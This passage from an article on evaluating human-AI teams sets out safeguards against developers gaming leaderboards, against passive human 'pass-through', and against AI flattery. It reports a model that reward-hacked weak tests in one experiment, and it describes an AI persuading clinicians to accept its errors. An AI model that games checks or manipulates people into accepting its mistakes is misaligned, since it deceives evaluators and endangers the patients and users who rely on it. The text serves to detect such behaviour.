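Choosing participants at random from a large pool would stop developers from coaching them or picking the most skilled. Tasks are hard to keep secret in a team test because a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to see them as people type them in. Hiding the tasks also doesn't stop a developer from entering 27 versions. To address that, Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. In the example with 63 people per version, the limit would cut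 the advantage due to luck from about 0.25 to 0.11 standard deviations.

**Reporting human minutes** exposes pass-through if the person only presses submit. The minutes should cover the whole task, including waiting and reading, and evaluators can check them against screen recordings. But a person who watches the AI for an hour and changes nothing will seem to have contributed an hour. Publishing the model's standalone score beside the team's reveals this, because the two scores will be almost the same.

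**Objective outcomes** are the best defence against flattery, as long as the check is thorough. In the programming half of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the objective reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests. The trained model wrote programs that passed the tests its judges thought of but failed others. Good average outcomes can also hide an AI that persuades people to accept its errors. To detect this, organisers could include cases that the AI is known to get wrong and report separately how many of those errors people catch. In the bleeding-risk study, an AI that talked clinicians out of every correction would have improved the average, but the team would have scored zero on this measure.
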